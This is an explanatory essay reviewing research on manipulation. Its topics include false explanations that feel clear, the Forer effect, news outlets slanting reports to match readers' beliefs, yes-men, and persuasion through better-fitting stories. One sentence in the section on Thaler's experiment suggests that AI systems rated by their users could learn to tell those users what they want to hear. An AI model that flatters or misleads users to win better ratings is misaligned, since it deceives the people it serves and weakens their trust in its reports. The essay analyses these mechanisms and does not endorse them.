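A manipulator has an advantage over an honest explainer because he doesn't have to be accurate. A doctor explaining a sore throat has to distinguish viruses from bacteria, and may need a swab to do it. A colleague can just say that antibiotics kill germs, which is easy to repeat and seems to cover colds, sore throats and earaches alike. The colleague probably believes this, but a manipulator who didn't could say it just as freely, and could choose whichever false explanation people found easiest to use.

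Nguyen's first case is the conspiracy theory. Drawing on a study by Kathleen Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, he describes the world-view that the American radio host Rush Limbaugh offered his listeners, in which Limbaugh's side was fighting for its life against malevolent enemies and no one was neutral. Anyone who accepted this could easily explain why apparently sincere people disagreed with them about morality, which is otherwise quite hard to do. Nguyen also quotes flat-Earth believers who told CNN that the universe now felt more manageable and that they felt empowered.

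A good conspiracy theory can also make criticism seem like confirmation. If Limbaugh predicts that the liberal media will accuse him of falsifying information, and they do, his listeners see the prediction come true. They can also explain the accusation effortlessly, which adds to their sense of clarity. The fulfilled prediction is weak evidence, because honest journalists would also accuse a host who made things up. The accusation is about as likely if he is lying as if his accusers are, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's view. But this still helps the host, because the accusation might otherwise have driven listeners away.

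In the second case, numerical metrics, no one has to intend to mislead. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered test scores into a database that linked them to official learning outcomes. Good scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking counted as evidence that a class taught not only critical thinking but also writing skills and moral reflection. The database then linked these results to the department's outcomes and finally to the university's "core values". Nguyen could see every link, justify his courses easily and rely on administrators to understand him. Yet because the system worked so smoothly, no one had a reason to wonder how a multiple-choice test could measure moral reflection.

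Nguyen accepts that large organisations need numbers and that some conspiracies are real. But he worries that people will use a convenient number where it doesn't belong, as when students judge their whole education by their average grade. He describes surroundings that cause unintended harm as hostile, in the sense that an excellent pastry shop is hostile to a diet. Whether such harm can count as manipulation is a separate dispute.

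### Feeling sure and being right

Nguyen describes the idea that clarity works as a signal to stop inquiring as only a plausible hypothesis. He argues that it would explain many separate observations from psychology, history and sociology, and he asks for more experiments. The cases have other explanations too. Conspiracy theories may appeal to people because they are flattering or come with a group of friends. Nguyen's account of metrics relies on the historian Theodore Porter, who thinks that numbers persuade because they seem scientific.

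Experiments provide better evidence that people can feel they understand a false explanation. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, made two versions of a video about force, each a little over two minutes long. Both had the same narrator, drawing style and example, a golf ball that comes to a stop after someone hits it. In the correct version, a force changes an object's motion, and friction stops the ball. An object with no force acting on it can be at rest or keep moving at a steady speed. In the false version, a moving object has force stored inside it, and the ball stops when this force runs out. The false version seems to fit everyday experience, such as a bicycle slowing down after the rider stops pedalling.

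The 149 participants were training to be primary school teachers in Germany, and 115 of them had taken no physics in their last three years at school. Each watched one version, chosen at random, and took the same test before and after. Some of the answer options were correct, and others matched the misconceptions. Viewers of the false version chose 34% of the misconceived answers beforehand and 65% afterwards. Among viewers of the correct version, this figure rose only from 33% to 35%, while the share of correct answers they chose rose from 45% to 63%.

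But the two groups were about equally sure of themselves. They rated how much they agreed, for example, that the video was scientifically correct, that they understood what force means in physics, and that they did not need to learn more about it. On a scale from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement), the average was 1.66 after the false video and 1.71 after the correct one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

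Kulgemeyer and Wittwer predicted that the false video would make people surer than the correct one, because it matches everyday experience, but it did not. Their experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that falsehoods feel clearer than truths. It also doesn't refute Nguyen's claim that manipulators have an advantage, since the researchers tried to make the videos equally polished, which a manipulator would have no reason to do. They also acknowledge that people may have believed the false video partly because it was part of a study.

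Viewers outside the laboratory don't seem to catch such errors reliably. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite a physics video on the German YouTube channel simpleclub that says a car has "a lot of force", which wrongly suggests that objects store force. By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. One commenter thought it was much better than their teacher's lessons.

A speaker's delivery can produce the same feeling, even when the content doesn't change. In the experiments reported in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning*, an instructor gave a lecture either with gestures, a lively voice and well-timed pauses, or hunched over a podium, reading from notes in a monotone. Students who saw the polished version thought they had learned more, but they did no better on a memory test, whether they took it immediately or a day later.

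Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found that students could even feel they had learned more from the class that taught them less. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two lessons. Each group had one lesson in which a fluent lecturer solved problems, and one in which the students tried to solve the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. Both kinds of lesson used the same handouts and solutions. After each lesson, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

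Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the classes in which they worked on the problems themselves than after the lectures, but they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 said these classes were disjointed, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. The lecturers said nothing false, but students who only listened did not make the mistakes that would have shown them what they didn't understand.

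Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the difference in how much students felt they had learned partly to the smoothness of the lectures. They report that students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion. However, the researchers did interview students to check that they took the first statement to be mainly about clarity, organisation and flow.

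A similar trial with 146 medical students in Texas had a different result. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) found that students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after an interactive session than after a lecture, and that their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. The results may differ because the medical students struggled less. They discussed each question for only a minute or two, whereas the Harvard students spent about five minutes on each problem, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* The medical students had also done team-based learning the year before. So the feeling of learning is not always misleading, but it seems to depend at least as much on how smoothly a lesson goes as on what people learn from it.

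These experiments show that people can feel they understand something when they don't. They provide less evidence about whether that feeling makes people stop looking for more information. Viewers of the false physics video agreed that they had little more to learn about force, but nobody tested whether they would have turned down another lesson. In the experiment about the school with the failing water supply, many readers who felt well informed were still curious to read more.

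### Should people ignore the feeling?

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople wrongly treat the sense of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct. According to Nguyen, Trout thinks this feeling is too open to bias, so scientists should largely disregard it and judge an explanation by whether it makes good predictions and passes tests.

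In *Making sense of understanding*, De Regt (2004) criticizes Trout for dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge or even dangerous, and defends a practical conception of it. The two views are compatible if understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds. We can then value the ability, and test whether we have it by trying to use it, while giving no weight to the feeling of understanding.

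Nguyen objects that Trout's advice suits science, where a community can work on a question for generations, but not a person who has to decide something by this evening. He instead wants people to be suspicious of ideas that explain everything without effort, just as many have learned to distrust snacks that taste a little too good because they suspect a food company designed them that way.

Suspicion would not have helped the viewers of the physics videos. Both versions seemed equally convincing, so anyone who distrusted the false one for seeming convincing would have distrusted the correct one too. Trout's method would have helped, and it can be quick. If a ball stops only because its stored force runs out, it should roll as far through long grass as across ice, and most people know that it doesn't. Nguyen is right that people can't test everything, but they can often find one prediction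 they already know is false. The harder part is thinking to look for it when the explanation seems fine.

### Vague messages

A message can also seem true because it is vague. The best-known demonstration is *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), by the psychologist Bertram Forer. The 39 students in his introductory psychology class asked to take a personality test he had devised, which covered topics like their hobbies and secret ambitions. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book.

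On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. They rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, and only one rated the test itself below 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every student raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing.

One of the statements was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of the 39 students accepted. It doesn't specify how critical, how often or about what. A student who reads it might remember lying awake over a stupid remark at a party. The memory is real and detailed, and the statement now seems to be about it. She supplied the detail herself, much as Aristotle's listener supplies the missing premise of an enthymeme, but she credits Forer's test with finding it. Similarly, 34 students accepted that they were sometimes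 outgoing and sometimes reserved, which covers nearly any memory. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", so the students did not simply agree with everything.

Most of the statements were probably true of most of the students. Forer argued that a statement true of everybody cannot distinguish one person from another, just as having two eyes does not identify anyone. Everyone is self-critical, for example, and people differ only in how much. A student would have received the same sketch whatever she was like, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio is one and the sketch should not have changed her opinion of the test. This is hard for her to see because she knows her own doubts well but hardly knows other people's.

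Students who accepted more of the statements gave the sketch higher ratings, but Forer found no significant relationship between the number of statements a student accepted and their rating of the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once a sketch fits well enough, people approve of the test and overlook the statements that don't fit. His data don't establish this, because with 39 students and nearly all the ratings at 4 or 5, a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect. He also had no comparison group that received sketches based on their actual answers, so we can't tell whether those sketches would have impressed students more.

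Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they actually gave, and none remembered a higher one. He thought the eight were protecting their self-esteem. If so, people may learn less from having been gullible than they should, because they remember being more sceptical than they were.

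The colleague could use vagueness too. He might tell the woman that she knows her own body, and that sometimes a person just needs something stronger. Both statements are too vague for a doctor to contradict, but she would think of antibiotics and the winter when she was ill for weeks, and feel that he understood her.

Speakers can fool themselves in the same way. Shortly before the experiment, a night-club graphologist offered to read Forer's character from his handwriting. He told Forer that his work had a scientific basis, and his proof was that his clients confirmed his readings.

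## Why does a speaker who confirms expectations seem more reliable?

Like Forer's graphologist, audiences often take agreement as a sign of quality when they judge their sources. *Spin Cycle*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, cites a survey in which nearly 30% of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News told them, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals.

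*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that even people who care only about the truth and reason by Bayes' rule will think better of a source that agrees with them. A news firm that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to tell its customers what they already believe, even when its own evidence contradicts it.

### Agreement as a sign of quality

In a simplified example with invented figures, a listener thinks claim A is 80% likely to be true. She is about to hear from a source who is equally likely to be someone who is always right or someone who flips a coin to choose between saying "A" and "not A".

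Imagine 200 such sources, each speaking about a different claim that she thinks 80% likely. Of the 100 perfect ones, 80 will say "A" and 20 "not A". The 100 coin-flippers will split evenly. So 130 sources say "A", and 80 of these are perfect, or about 62%. Another 70 say "not A", and only 20 of these are perfect, or about 29%. Bayes' rule gives the same results:

P(perfect | says A) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

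P(perfect | says not A) = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

Suppose a listener is 80% confident in A and thinks there is a 50% chance that a source is reliable rather than guessing by coin flip. If he says "A", her confidence in his reliability rises to 62% and her confidence in A rises to 92%, even though she has checked nothing. If he says "not A", she concludes that he is probably guessing, and she still thinks A is 57% likely.

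Now suppose one source is neither perfect nor a coin-flipper, and the listener doesn't know such people exist. He has evidence that makes him 75% sure that A is false, and he wants her to think he is perfect. If she will never learn the truth, his reputation will be 33 points lower if he is honest than if he lies. If she does learn it, his reputation falls to zero if he was wrong, because a perfect source is never wrong. If he was right, it rises to 67%, because all the perfect sources would have been right but only half the coin-flippers. The table shows the average probability she will assign to his being perfect.

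| Chance that the truth comes out | If he says "A" | If he says "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 29% |
| 25% | 50% | 34% |
| 50% | 39% | 39% |
| 75% | 28% | 45% |
| 100% | 17% | 50% |

Below about 50%, he does better by telling her what she expects.

### Why readers who see through it don't stop it

This listener is naive, because it doesn't occur to her that a source might be trying to please her. The readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model know about this incentive and allow for it. In the model, a news firm is either high-quality or normal, and readers don't know which. A high-quality firm sees the truth and always reports it. A normal firm gets a signal that is right with probability π, and can report whatever it likes. Readers initially believe that A is true with probability θ, which is above one half. They read the report and act on it, and then, with probability μ, they learn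 the truth. Finally, they revise their opinion of the firm, whose future profits depend on that opinion. The firm has no political aims, and its readers don't want to be flattered.

Suppose readers think A is 80% likely to be true (θ), a normal firm's signal is right 90% of the time (π), and the truth never comes out. Over 100 stories, a high-quality firm would report A 80 times. A normal firm's signal would point to A only 74 times, because it would miss 8 of the 80 true cases and wrongly point to A in 2 of the 20 false ones. An honest normal firm would therefore contradict its readers more often than a high-quality firm does, and readers would be right to count each contradiction against it. This gives a normal firm a reason to suppress some of the stories that contradict its readers. But it can't suppress them all, because then only high-quality firms would ever contradict readers, and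 a contradiction would prove that a firm was high-quality.

The two pressures balance when the normal firm also reports A 80 times, which means changing 6 of its 26 "not A" signals. In general, the share that it changes is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π],

which here is 0.06/0.26, or 23%. The share increases with the strength of the readers' belief and decreases with the accuracy of the firm's signal.

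Both kinds of firm now report A equally often, so readers can't use the reports to tell which kind they are reading. The normal firm gains no reputation by slanting its news, and its reports are right about 88 times in 100 instead of 90. Promising honesty wouldn't solve the problem, because readers who believed the promise would reward the firm for breaking it. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if high-quality firms are rare enough, a rule that forced firms to be honest could make them better off without harming readers.

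### What happens when someone checks

The model predicts that slant decreases as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and disappears once that likelihood is high enough. Weather forecasting is a good example, since anyone can check a forecast by looking out of the window the next day. A forecaster who predicted snow in New Mexico in July would seem incompetent at first, but people would change their minds if it snowed. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite studies in which it rained about 20% of the time when forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain.

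But weather forecasts are also useful, so people may want them to be accurate for that reason alone. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at sport, where feelings are strong and most readers have little at stake. They compared the *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often, with no overall favouritism. Forecasts of company earnings also fit the model. Analysts overestimate earnings more for firms whose earnings fluctuate, where a bad forecast is harder to recognise. But the researcher who found this thought that analysts were flattering firms to gain access to information, which also fits the data.

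In the model, competition reduces slant because rivals can check a story. After one firm breaks it, the others learn the truth and report it to protect their own reputations. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to come across a correction, so the first firm has less reason to slant. This requires independent owners. If one owner has several outlets of the same quality, an outlet that contradicted another would damage the owner's reputation, so they all repeat the same story, and adding more outlets doesn't reduce slant.

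To test this, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how evenly 74 local television stations in 58 American markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 election. Each additional station with local news in a market was associated with a split about a third of a standard deviation more even. The result held when they controlled for region, population and income. But equal time is not the same as accuracy, and the measure doesn't show which candidate got more time, so it can't show that stations favoured the candidate their viewers preferred, as the theory predicts.

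The effect of competition may also depend on how sure readers are. Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, models readers who can buy from one outlet, from both or from neither. When they hold a fairly strong belief, a single outlet with evidence against it reports honestly only if

μ × P(evidence is right) ≥ μ × P(evidence is wrong) + (1 − μ).

For an outlet to report honestly, events must prove it right at least half the time. With evidence that is 75% reliable, the truth has to come out at least two-thirds of the time. A second outlet can make honesty easier, because readers may keep buying both if both report the same unwelcome news. When readers are close to undecided, competition makes honesty harder. These readers need news so much that they would keep buying from a single outlet even after an unwelcome report. But if two outlets disagree and nobody learns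 the truth, readers keep the one that confirmed their belief, so an outlet that reports unwelcome news risks losing them. Panova suggests that competition makes reporting more honest on subjects like the weather and less honest on subjects like politics or climate change.

### Do people just like to hear that they are right?

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Their newspapers slant by choosing what to print. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", leave out the earlier figure and quote a gloomy economist. Another can announce a "Turnaround in Sight", mention only the small increase and quote a cheerful one. Neither has printed anything false. (Papers can also put a new interpretation on facts that readers already have.)

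Readers in this model dislike news that is far from what they believe, but they also dislike heavy slant. If they dislike both equally, the most profitable report is halfway between the data and their belief. For example, if the data are at +4 on a scale and the readers' belief is at −2, that report is at +1.

When all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant, because both papers want the same customers. When readers disagree, a single paper aims for the middle, but two papers move apart to avoid competing on price. If readers' beliefs run from −1 to +1, the papers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, which is more extreme than any reader's belief. Someone who read both could recover the facts, since each prints what the other leaves out.

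The two theories therefore disagree about competition. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect an independent rival to reduce slant, or at least not increase it, when readers share a belief. They find that when the public is divided, each side may end up with its own slanted paper, but both papers may also be honest. A paper with equal numbers of readers on each side gains nothing from slanting, because any report will please one half and annoy the other.

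Readers who want accuracy should be put off when they discover that an outlet leaves things out, whichever side the omission favours, while readers who want confirmation should mind only when it favours the other side. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) tested this on more than 7,000 American voters. In one experiment, participants learned that an official report had found that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half were then told that the *Boston Herald* had mentioned both findings, and half that it had mentioned only the lost jobs. (Both were true, because the paper had run two articles.) Everyone could then sign up for a newsletter of the paper's articles. A second experiment used a Republican health plan, and this time the omission favoured the Democrats.

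Both Biden and Trump voters expected the newsletter to be less accurate when the paper had left something out. But among Biden voters, sign-ups fell by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%, when the omission favoured Republicans, and by only 2.6 points when it favoured Democrats. Among Trump voters, they fell by 5.2 points, from 19.1%, when the omission favoured Democrats, and hardly changed when it favoured Republicans. Since neither group signed up more often when the omission favoured its own party, accuracy seems to matter to them too. Chopra and colleagues estimate that wanting accurate news and wanting news that confirms one's beliefs are about equally important.

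This is good evidence that some readers want confirmation, which Gentzkow and Shapiro's model doesn't assume. It doesn't show that their mechanism is wrong, because the participants had seen what the newspaper left out. Readers normally haven't, so they have to guess how good the newspaper is from the report itself. According to an earlier version of the paper by Chopra and colleagues, Shleifer later came to think it "perhaps more plausible" that readers sincerely believe confirming news is more accurate.

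An experiment in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) suggests that both motives can operate together. American social media users sent each other messages about questions such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. The sender knew the correct answer and how likely the receiver thought each answer was, and chose whether to send a true or a false message. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler paid some senders according to these ratings, and they sent false messages 7.3 percentage points more often than the others, an increase of about a third. Even when receivers had the same initial beliefs, these senders were 7.1 points more likely to lie if the false answer suited the receiver's party than if the true one did. Senders whose pay didn't depend on the ratings made no such distinction.

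Rewarding senders for seeming truthful made them less truthful. Receivers did not notice, and rated both groups of senders about equally. The senders also overestimated how much party loyalty would affect the ratings, so some of their lies probably gained them little. Audiences that rate their sources of information, as users of AI systems do, could create a similar incentive.

### Yes-men

Managers can create this incentive without meaning to. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes a firm that wants its workers to make an effort but can assess them only through a supervisor's judgement. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model in simple terms. Suppose a manager guesses that the best price for a new product is £60 and asks an employee to research it. She wants to reward careful work, but nobody will ever find out the best price, so she can check his figure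 only against her own. This is a sensible test as long as he doesn't know her guess, because careful research will tend to bring him closer to the truth, and so closer to her figure. But if his research says £40 and he finds out that she favours £60, he will do better to report £60. Her guess then seems to have independent support, although he has only repeated it.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up such performance pay to keep its workers honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect the most slant under these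 same conditions.

A post on Overcoming Bias objects that a manager in Prendergast's model should keep her opinion secret, while real managers with yes-men usually make theirs obvious. The post suggests that these managers want to show dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. If so, some managers do not want the information that the model assumes they are paying for.

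### When judging sources by what one knows fails

It can still be sensible to judge a source by what one already knows. If a newspaper reports that someone has spotted Elvis Presley in Central Park, readers have good reason to doubt the newspaper. A pharmacist is right to distrust a website that recommends antibiotics for colds. The listener with the 200 sources also judged them correctly, provided that 80% of the claims she thinks 80% likely are true.

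If only 20% of these beliefs are true, her method misleads her. Now 20 of the perfect sources say "A" and 80 say "not A", while the coin-flippers still split evenly. Of the 70 sources who agree with her, 20 (29%) are perfect, but she thinks 62% are. Of the 130 who disagree, 80 (62%) are perfect, but she thinks only 29% are. She therefore puts more trust in the less reliable group, which makes her surer of the beliefs that led her to trust it. The woman with the cold is in this position when she compares her colleague, who agrees with her about antibiotics, with a doctor who doesn't.

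Even a well-calibrated listener can go wrong if the source knows what she thinks. Her trust rose from 50% to 62% because she assumed that bad sources make random mistakes. Suppose instead that bad sources are flatterers who always say what she expects, much as the woman's agreeable colleague does. Then 80 of 100 perfect sources and all 100 flatterers say "A", so agreement should lower her trust from 50% to 44%, and anyone who contradicts her must be perfect.

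*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how people can fail to learn which sources are good when nobody ever finds out the truth. People in its model judge news sources by how well the reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. Suppose a woman knows that her reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect source would then have a correlation of just 0.1 with her conclusions. If her reasoning also leans slightly towards her party, with a correlation of 0.1, a source that merely repeats the party line will match her conclusions as well as a perfect source would, so she will take it to be perfect.

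She can also become overconfident in her own reasoning. Following more varied news sources might help her, but Gentzkow and colleagues find that it can also leave her trust unchanged or make it worse, because she judges the new sources by the same biased reasoning.

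## How can a persuader mislead with facts the audience already has?

A persuader can mislead people by changing how they interpret facts they already know. A newspaper that slants the news instead chooses which facts its readers see. Suppose the woman with the cold remembers taking antibiotics for two earlier colds. One cleared up in a few days and the other lasted for weeks. The second cold should make her doubt the pills, but her colleague says she must have started them too late that time. She now takes both colds as evidence that antibiotics work.

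A persuader can mislead people by changing how they interpret facts they already know. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this *model persuasion*. A model is an interpretation, or story, that implies how likely the known facts were under each possibility. For example, American presidential candidates who do badly in Iowa's early contest tell donors that "They pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire". The donors already know the Iowa result, and the candidates use the slogan to persuade them to ignore it.

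### The story that fits best

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people who hear several stories adopt the one that makes the known facts most probable, given their prior. They then apply Bayes' rule as if that story were true. The probability that a story gives to the facts is its *fit*. For an investment fund that is either skilled or ordinary,

fit = P(record | skilled) × P(skilled) + P(record | ordinary) × P(ordinary).

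Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund does worse than the market for three years and then beats it for two. An ordinary fund beats the market half the time and a skilled one 80% of the time, and an investor thinks that 20% of funds are skilled. A skilled fund would produce this record with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.005, and an ordinary fund with probability of about 0.031. The fit of the true account, in which the fund's skill never changed, is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.031, or about 0.026. The investor's belief that the fund is skilled should fall from 20% to 0.001/0.026, or about 4%.

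A broker who wants the investor to buy into the fund says that a new team arrived in year four and that the earlier results were chance. The three losses, which had a probability of one in eight by chance, then no longer count against the team. Under this story, the fund's full record has a probability of 0.08 if the new team is skilled and 0.031 if it is ordinary. With a prior chance of skill of 0.2, the story's fit, or the overall probability of the record under it, is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.031, or about 0.041. The investor's belief that the team is skilled rises to 0.016/0.041, or about 39%. The broker's invented story fits the record better than the truth does, so the investor adopts it and becomes nearly ten times as confident in the team as she should be.

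The true account is less convincing than the broker's because it leaves luck unexplained. Five years can produce 32 different records, and an honest account has to give each of them some probability. The broker waits to see which one occurs, then places the change of team where it helps him most. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore expect false stories to do best where chance matters most, as in financial markets. More data may not help, because a longer record gives the persuader more places to say that this time is different. He can interpret a politician's long career in many ways, but he is constrained by facts with only one possible meaning, such as that a 29-year-old is too young to be president of the United States.

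The size of the effect depends on how the investor treats a new story. The theory assumes that she gives every story she hears an equal chance at the start and then adopts only one. If she instead thought there was a one-in-ten chance of such a change of team and gave weight to both accounts, her belief in the fund's skill would be about 9%, not 39%. She could also ask when the team arrived, so a careful broker would say instead that the managers "found their feet" in year four, a claim she can't check. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend their assumption by noting that even social scientists struggle to allow for the freedom to fit a theory to data after seeing it. They report that their main results hold, in weaker form, when listeners average over stories or distrust biased persuaders.

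### How far a story can move people

Bayes' rule limits what a story can achieve:

posterior = P(facts | claim) × prior / fit.

The better a story fits the facts, the less it can change anyone's mind. If the facts were just what everyone should have expected, they are no reason to think differently. The posterior can't be greater than the prior divided by the fit, because no probability is greater than 1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam measure *movement* by the largest ratio of posterior to prior among the possibilities, and prove that a story's fit can be at most 1 divided by its movement.

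This is why nobody can use a single successful free throw to prove that a basketball player is the next LeBron James. The throw could prove it only if successful free throws were about as rare as players like James, and everyone knows they are common.

The limit is much looser when the true account fits the facts badly. The true account of the fund has a fit of only 0.026, so the broker could tell a bolder story in which skilled managers always lose for three years while they build up their investments and then win for two, and ordinary managers never have such a record. This story has a fit of 0.2, nearly eight times as high, and would make the investor certain that the fund is skilled. Few real investors would believe it. The theory therefore needs a separate assumption about which stories people will consider, and it doesn't explain why they will consider them.

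### When persuaders compete

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of the news, a rival could help readers by finding out the truth, but rivals who only reinterpret known facts have nothing new to reveal. Suppose a second broker wants the investor to avoid the fund. Each broker can beat the other only with a story that fits the fund's record better, and the better a story fits, the less it can change her mind. The competition ends with the story that any fund would have had this record. That story fits perfectly and leaves her estimate at 20%, where it began.

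| Story about the fund | Fit | Belief that it is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Its skill never changed (true) | 0.026 | 4% |
| A new team arrived in year four | 0.041 | 39% |
| Skilled funds always have this record and ordinary funds never do | 0.20 | 100% |
| Ordinary funds always have this record and skilled funds have it one time in six | 0.83 | 4% |
| Any fund would have had this record | 1.00 | 20% |

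Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that this is the only stable outcome when persuaders want to move people in opposite directions and the audience will consider any story. They suggest this may explain why beliefs about subjects like climate change are so hard to change, even though a single conversation can sometimes change someone's mind about politics. In the example, competition protects the investor from the 39% story but also stops her from learning that the fund is probably ordinary.

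If an honest adviser gives the true account, the investor will prefer any story with a fit above 0.026. He could instead say that ordinary funds always have this record and skilled funds have it one time in six. This is false, but it leads the investor to the correct belief that the fund has a 4% chance of being skilled, and no better-fitting story could raise that belief above 24%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who insist on accurate explanations, such as a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some variation in temperature is just noise, are at a disadvantage. But the adviser's false story would give the investor a bad reason for her correct belief, and she would probably misjudge the next fund.

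Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, considers collecting less precise data as a remedy that doesn't require lying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a voter thinks a policy has a 45% chance of working and will support it at 50%. With no further information, she opposes it and is wrong in 45 cases out of 100. A perfect study would show failure in 55 cases. The true reading of that result has a fit of only 0.55, so a politician who favours the policy can raise her belief to as much as 0.45/0.55, or 82%. She then supports the policy whatever the study shows, and is wrong in 55 cases. Suppose instead that a vaguer study gives a bad result in 90 cases, made up of all 55 failures and 35 of the 45 successes. The politician can no longer find a better-fitting story that wins her support, and she is wrong in only 35 cases.

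Jain's result gives researchers a reason to withhold some detail, but only while people trust them. Jain also finds that the persuader gains power as trust in the researcher falls, so researchers could end up worse off if the public catches them withholding data.

### Private messages

A persuader needs different stories for people who start from different beliefs. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a broker wants Pat and Oscar to invest in a fund that had high returns last year. Each will invest if he is more than 50% sure the fund is good.

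Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. When he sees a fund with high returns, he is therefore 43% sure that it is good. The broker tells him that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them about 19% of the time. Pat finds that this explains the fund's returns as well as his own view did, and he becomes 57% sure that the fund is good.

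Oscar thinks that 40% of funds are good, and that good and bad funds alike have a 64% chance of high returns. He is not surprised by the fund's high returns last year, so the broker's story has to make them seem just as likely. The broker tells him that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 40% of the time, which makes Oscar about 63% sure that the fund is good.

The broker can't use either story on both men. Oscar would reject Pat's story because it makes high returns too rare. Pat would accept Oscar's, but it would leave him only 38% sure. Publishing both stories wouldn't work either, because Pat would find Oscar's more convincing than the one meant for him. A public message can also backfire. If Pat had started at 25%, his own reasoning would have brought him to the 50% mark, and Oscar's story would have lowered that to 45%.

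Private messages have this advantage only when listeners differ both in their prior beliefs and in how they interpret the facts on their own. The broker also has to know both of these things about Pat and Oscar, whereas a political campaign can only estimate what each voter thinks.

### Stories told in advance

The broker builds his stories after seeing the fund's results, but Aina (2024) shows in *Tailored Stories* that a persuader can mislead people without knowing what they will see, if he gives them several stories beforehand. In one example, a politician wants voters to regard him as the rightful winner of an election whatever the official result, so before the vote he tells them both that the system is fair and that it is rigged.

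In a simple version with invented figures, one story is that officials always announce the true winner, and the other is that they always announce the wrong one. A voter is 70% sure that the politician will really win. If officials announce that he won, that announcement had a probability of 70% under the fair-count story and only 30% under the rigged-count story, so she concludes that the count was fair and he won. If they announce that he lost, the probabilities are reversed, so she concludes that the count was rigged and, again, that he won. A Bayesian reasoner who kept to one interpretation could become surer of his victory after at most one of the two announcements, because if one result is evidence for a claim, the opposite result must be evidence against it.

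A voter who is only 30% sure that the candidate won hears the same two stories and becomes certain that he lost, whatever officials announce. In an earlier version of the paper, Aina (2023) proves that two conflicting stories of this kind always push people's beliefs further apart if those beliefs differ enough to begin with. Aina applies this to the 2020 American presidential election. Before that election, Donald Trump alleged that the vote could be rigged against him, especially through postal ballots. Aina acknowledges that the evidence from the election is only suggestive.

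Speaking before the result is known makes a persuader more believable, since voters may be suspicious of a politician who first mentions rigging after he has lost. But it also restricts the persuader, because a story designed for one result may be the best explanation of another. Aina finds that when there are two possibilities and two results, people who start out thinking both possibilities equally likely are the easiest to manipulate, and a persuader can lead them to any belief.

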